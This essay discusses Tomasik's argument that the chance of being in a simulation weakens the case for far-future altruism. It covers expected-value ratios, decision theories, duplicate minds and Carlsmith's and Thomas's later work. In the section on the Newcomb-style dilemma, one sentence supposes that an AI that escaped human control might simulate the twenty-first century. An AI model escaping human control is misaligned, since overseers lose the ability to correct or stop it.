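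The same thing happens with simulations. Let N be 10³⁰ times E, and suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody runs detailed simulations of our period and a 50 per cent chance that F is 10⁻⁶. A halfer who considers only their own position has at least a 50 per cent chance of being an original, so the ratio is about 5 × 10³⁰ and fanaticism returns in full. Someone who chooses for all copies gets a ratio of only 20 million, because simulations, if they exist, are numerous enough to dominate the average.

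Tomasik argues that helping your neighbours could have astronomical effects if your reasoning determines what all your copies do. This is his reply to people who say that only far-future work can have such effects. His argument needs only a modest probability that simulations containing these copies exist, such as 1 per cent or even 0.01 per cent. If F is 10⁻⁶ when they exist and zero when they don't, the ratios are a billion and 100 billion respectively, both far smaller than 10³⁰. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites Chalmers's credence of roughly 25 per cent in being simulated, which is well above the probability Tomasik needs.

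A thirder can reach the same answer without choosing for anyone else, because they give more weight to possibilities that contain more people in their position. In the Napoleon case, a thirder puts their chance of being Napoleon at about one in 500 million, so acting like him saves only 0.02 lives in expectation. Carlsmith defends a rule of this kind for assigning credences, but admits the troubling consequence that it seems to make a person certain that the universe is infinite. In an infinite universe, the rule itself starts to break down, along with the kind of counting that Tomasik's ratio depends on.

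The Napoleon advice is sometimes right, but its usual justification leaves out half the comparison. On Tomasik's figures, an altruist who chooses for all copies should still work on the far future, because ten million is greater than one. They would have to change their mind if better estimates of T and D reversed the result.

### What if simulations last a long time?

If some simulations continue into the space age, their inhabitants can influence a long future too. In Tomasik's example, an original civilisation runs two simulations, each with a fifth as much future as its own. Together, the three influence 1.4 times as much future as the original does alone, so the value of long-term work rises by 40 per cent.

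The total can't rise much further, because the experience in all the simulated futures can't exceed what the civilisation can compute. Even if it used all its computing power for these simulations, the value of long-term work would only double. Tomasik thinks about one per cent is more realistic, since civilisations would have other uses for their computers. Simulations run by aliens could add more, but only if the aliens were unusually interested in us. Long simulations may also contain civilisations that run short simulations of their own, so many of our copies would still have short futures.

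Very short simulations are a bigger problem for his argument. A programme that converts lawns over ten years achieves nothing in a simulation that ends tonight. If only a tenth of the simulated experience at our stage is in worlds that last long enough for the programme to help, F effectively falls to a tenth of its value, and the ratio rises from ten million to 100 million. An altruist who takes simulations seriously should therefore prefer short-term projects that work quickly, much as Hanson recommends living for today for the same reason.

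### Does repeating a good deed make it better?

With Tomasik's F and a future 10³⁰ times as large as the present, there would be about 10²⁴ simulated Earths for each original. Suppose you relieve someone's pain, and your copies do the same for that person's copies. If exact repetitions of an experience add no value, all this counts as relieving only one pain. The ratio then goes back up to 10³¹, as long as minds in the far future are varied, so the objection, if correct, would fully restore fanaticism.

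He offers several replies. One comes from Bostrom, who observed that in an infinite universe every possible brain state probably exists somewhere, whatever we do. If repetitions didn't count, we could never cause any pain or pleasure that mattered, which is very hard to believe. Another is that it isn't clear what makes two minds duplicates. Two laptops that run the same program match in their logic but differ in their materials, location and users.

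His most useful reply is that the simulations would rarely be identical. Separate civilisations are unlikely to reproduce every neuron identically, and a scientist has little reason to run exactly the same history twice. Your decisions probably don't depend on whether a particular neuron fires, so slightly different versions of you could still make the same choices. They would be copies of you for decision-making, even though their experiences wouldn't be exactly the same.

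Someone could answer that near-repetitions don't count either. It would then seem less bad for identical twins with similar lives to die horribly than for two very different people to. Tomasik finds this implausible but expects some philosophers to accept it, and in his original paper he concedes that they may not find his argument very convincing.

### What if simulated people feel nothing?

Suppose simulated minds have no experiences. Helping people in simulations would then be worthless, but so would most of what longtermists hope to achieve, because most minds in a vast future would probably be digital. If there is a probability q that digital minds are conscious, the ratio becomes

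qTD / (E/N + qF)

As long as qF is much larger than E/N, q almost cancels out. If q is one in ten and N is 10³⁰ times E, the ratio is still ten million. Only someone who expects a vast future of biological minds can use this objection to favour the long term.

The same reply works, though less exactly, against Leuenberger's weighting, on which simulated people matter less because picking them out of the universe takes a longer program. People in the far future would also be hard to pick out, so they would count for less too. Tomasik says that finding out how this affects the comparison would take a detailed calculation.

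There may also be simulated people without unsimulated copies, for instance in a world where simulators have inserted miracles. Such people can only do short-term good, so they strengthen Tomasik's case. If human brains depend on quantum effects that are too hard to simulate, there may be no simulated copies of us, which would favour the long term. We can't rule out either possibility, which adds to the uncertainty about F.

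### Could short-term help do harm?

The earlier worry that reducing wildlife would free computing power for simulating more of it may be minor. Tomasik suggests that in an accurate simulation 99 per cent of the computing might go to groundwater, soil chemistry, ocean currents and other lifeless processes. Halving the amount of life would then reduce the computing needed by only 0.5 per cent. Even if the simulators used all the freed computing power to run more worlds like ours, the total amount of life would fall by 49.7 per cent instead of 50.

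The simulators might also use the saved computing power for something worse than simulating wildlife. Much of what an advanced civilisation computes may involve no experience at all, so replacing animals with other computations would probably reduce suffering, though Tomasik admits this isn't certain. Altruists can avoid most of this worry by choosing projects that hardly change how much computing power the simulation needs. For example, killing farm animals more humanely prevents terrible experiences in every copy of our world.

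Other well-meant projects could do harm in a simulation. If simulators model wild animals crudely until someone looks closely, putting cameras in a forest might cause the simulators to create animals that can suffer. In an example with made-up probabilities, Tomasik supposes a 50 per cent chance that the simulators already model the animals in full detail, in which case monitoring lets us reduce their suffering by 10 per cent. He supposes a 5 per cent chance that monitoring makes the simulators add the detail, which creates 90 per cent of the usual suffering where there was almost none. In the remaining cases, the animals stay too simple to matter. The expected benefit is 5 per cent of the usual suffering and the expected harm is 4.5 per cent, so they nearly cancel out.

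### When only a few people are real

F counts only simulations that include most of the people and animals on Earth. There could be many more that contain a single mind or a small group. Simulators could run billions of simulations with only you in them using the computing needed to simulate everyone alive. If such solo simulations were common, most of your copies would have nobody to help, and you might conclude that you should look after yourself.

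Tomasik thinks this justifies only slightly more selfishness. Simulators who want billions of copies of you in particular are probably much rarer than those who want a varied population that happens to include you. Like Chalmers, he doubts that simulators could easily fake the people you know, so it may be easiest to simulate everybody.

Famous and powerful people may have more solitary copies than the rest of us, but Tomasik doesn't think they should be more selfish. They can do more good than most people with less personal sacrifice, and few of them suffer so badly that focusing on themselves would achieve much.

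Simulations with few minds have a larger effect on whom an altruist should help. Suppose that for every simulation with both people and wild animals, there are 20 with people but no wild animals, the upper end of a range that Tomasik considers possible. A project that helps people then works in 21 times as many simulations as one that helps wild animals. The animal project is the better choice only if it does more than 21 times as much good wherever it works. That is a large difference, but it is possible because insects and other wild animals vastly outnumber people.

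The same reasoning somewhat favours people close to you, because smaller simulations may leave out distant strangers. Tomasik says this may be the first good justification for giving slightly more moral weight to people we can observe directly. Strictly, it is a reason to expect that help for those people will reach someone more often, since a distant stranger who does exist matters just as much.

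You can also compare your options by multiplying the number of copies of you by how much good each copy can do. The smaller a simulation is, the more copies of you there may be in simulations of that size, but the fewer beings each copy can help. Nobody knows which size gives the largest product. Long-term work in base reality is at one extreme, with few copies and an enormous effect for each, and pleasing yourself in a solitary simulation is at the other.

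### Is this another Newcomb problem?

*Is Our Universe A Newcomb's Paradox Simulation?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that we are likely to be simulated because we seem suspiciously well placed. We seem to live just before humanity spreads through space, and longtermists seem to be the first people to take that seriously. The post adds that if we are simulated, it might make sense to pursue our own pleasure.

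It then describes a dilemma. If you give up pleasure to work for the long-term future, people like you probably do the same, so the future goes well and its inhabitants run many simulations of this period. You are then almost certainly in one of them, and your sacrifice was pointless. If you choose pleasure instead, so do the others, and nobody runs the simulations. You were then in base reality, and you gave up the chance to make the long-term future go well.

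A reader replied that causal and evidential decision theory would probably agree here, so this isn't really a Newcomb problem. Both theories do recommend the effort in a simple numerical example. Suppose the good future is worth 10¹² times as much as your pleasure, depends entirely on your effort and would contain a million simulations of you. An evidential decision theorist who cares about everyone makes the effort because doing so is evidence that the good future exists. A causal decision theorist who expects to make the effort has about a one in a million chance of being the original, so the effort is worth about a million times as much as the pleasure. If they expect to choose pleasure, they are sure that they are the original, and the effort is worth even more.

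The two decision theories disagree if the future is worth only 1,000 times as much as your pleasure. The evidential decision theorist still makes the effort, but the causal decision theorist has the same problem as Margaret. If they lean towards the effort, they are probably simulated and should choose pleasure, but if they lean towards pleasure, they are the original and should make the effort. However, a civilisation that could run a million simulations of you would probably have a future worth much more than 1,000 times one person's pleasure, so the reader seems right about the realistic cases.

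The reader also rejected the premise that giving up on the long-term future would prevent the simulations. An AI that escaped human control might simulate the twenty-first century for its own purposes, and so might aliens who wanted to learn about other civilisations. If so, choosing pleasure is little evidence that you are in base reality. The case for pleasure also requires that your simulation contains nobody else worth helping. Since you can't be sure how many other people are real, the reader thought you should still act altruistically.

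### More recent work in philosophy

Carlsmith's thesis examines several ideas that could upset longtermism, including simulations. He finds these ideas interesting because they come from the same willingness to follow large numbers to strange conclusions that leads people to longtermism. He borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of this kind of reasoning to a train to "crazy town". A longtermist who accepts the reasoning for the sake of 10⁵² future people can't easily explain why they should reject it when it leads to simulations.

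According to Carlsmith, the possibility of simulations threatens longtermism even for someone sure they are in base reality. By the argument from priors in the first section, if we are not simulated, there are probably few simulations of people like us, and our descendants are unlikely to run many. They might choose not to, but they might also die out or never acquire the technology. Confidence that we are in base reality should therefore make us somewhat less confident that our future is vast. Tomasik's ratio doesn't capture this effect separately, because it takes N and F as given.

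*Simulation expectation* (Thomas, 2021) offers a new argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. As Carlsmith explains it, if we are not simulated, we should expect there to be very many simulated people for each unsimulated one, which makes it hard to stay confident that we are unsimulated. Carlsmith replies that we don't have to expect this, because an unsimulated person who has understood the simulation argument can conclude that simulations are probably rare.

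This dispute matters less to an altruist than it might seem. With Tomasik's figures and N at 10³⁰ times E, your chance of being an original is about one in 10²⁴, yet the long term still outweighs the near term by ten million to one. So even if Thomas is right and we are almost certainly simulated, that doesn't show we should put the near future first. It would matter most to people who think of themselves as a single copy and refuse to base their choices on very small probabilities of very large effects.

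Carlsmith doesn't decide whether simulations defeat longtermism or merely lower the expected value of long-term work. He says the answer depends partly on which decision theory is right, how likely a simulation is to have a long future and what opportunities there are to do good sooner. He is generally inclined to leave such questions to a wiser civilisation, and so to help humanity become one. But he points out that we can't rely on this approach here, because if we are in a simulation, those wiser descendants may never exist.

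Tomasik favours a mix of short-term work, long-term work and further research, though he thinks someone who simply maximises expected value might do mostly long-term work. Some projects help in both the short and long term. Carlsmith lists preventing engineered pandemics and wars between great powers among the causes that longtermists already support and that also look at least good on near-term grounds. Preventing a pandemic this decade would save lives in any simulation that runs long enough and contains people who could fall ill, and in base reality it may also protect the long-term future.
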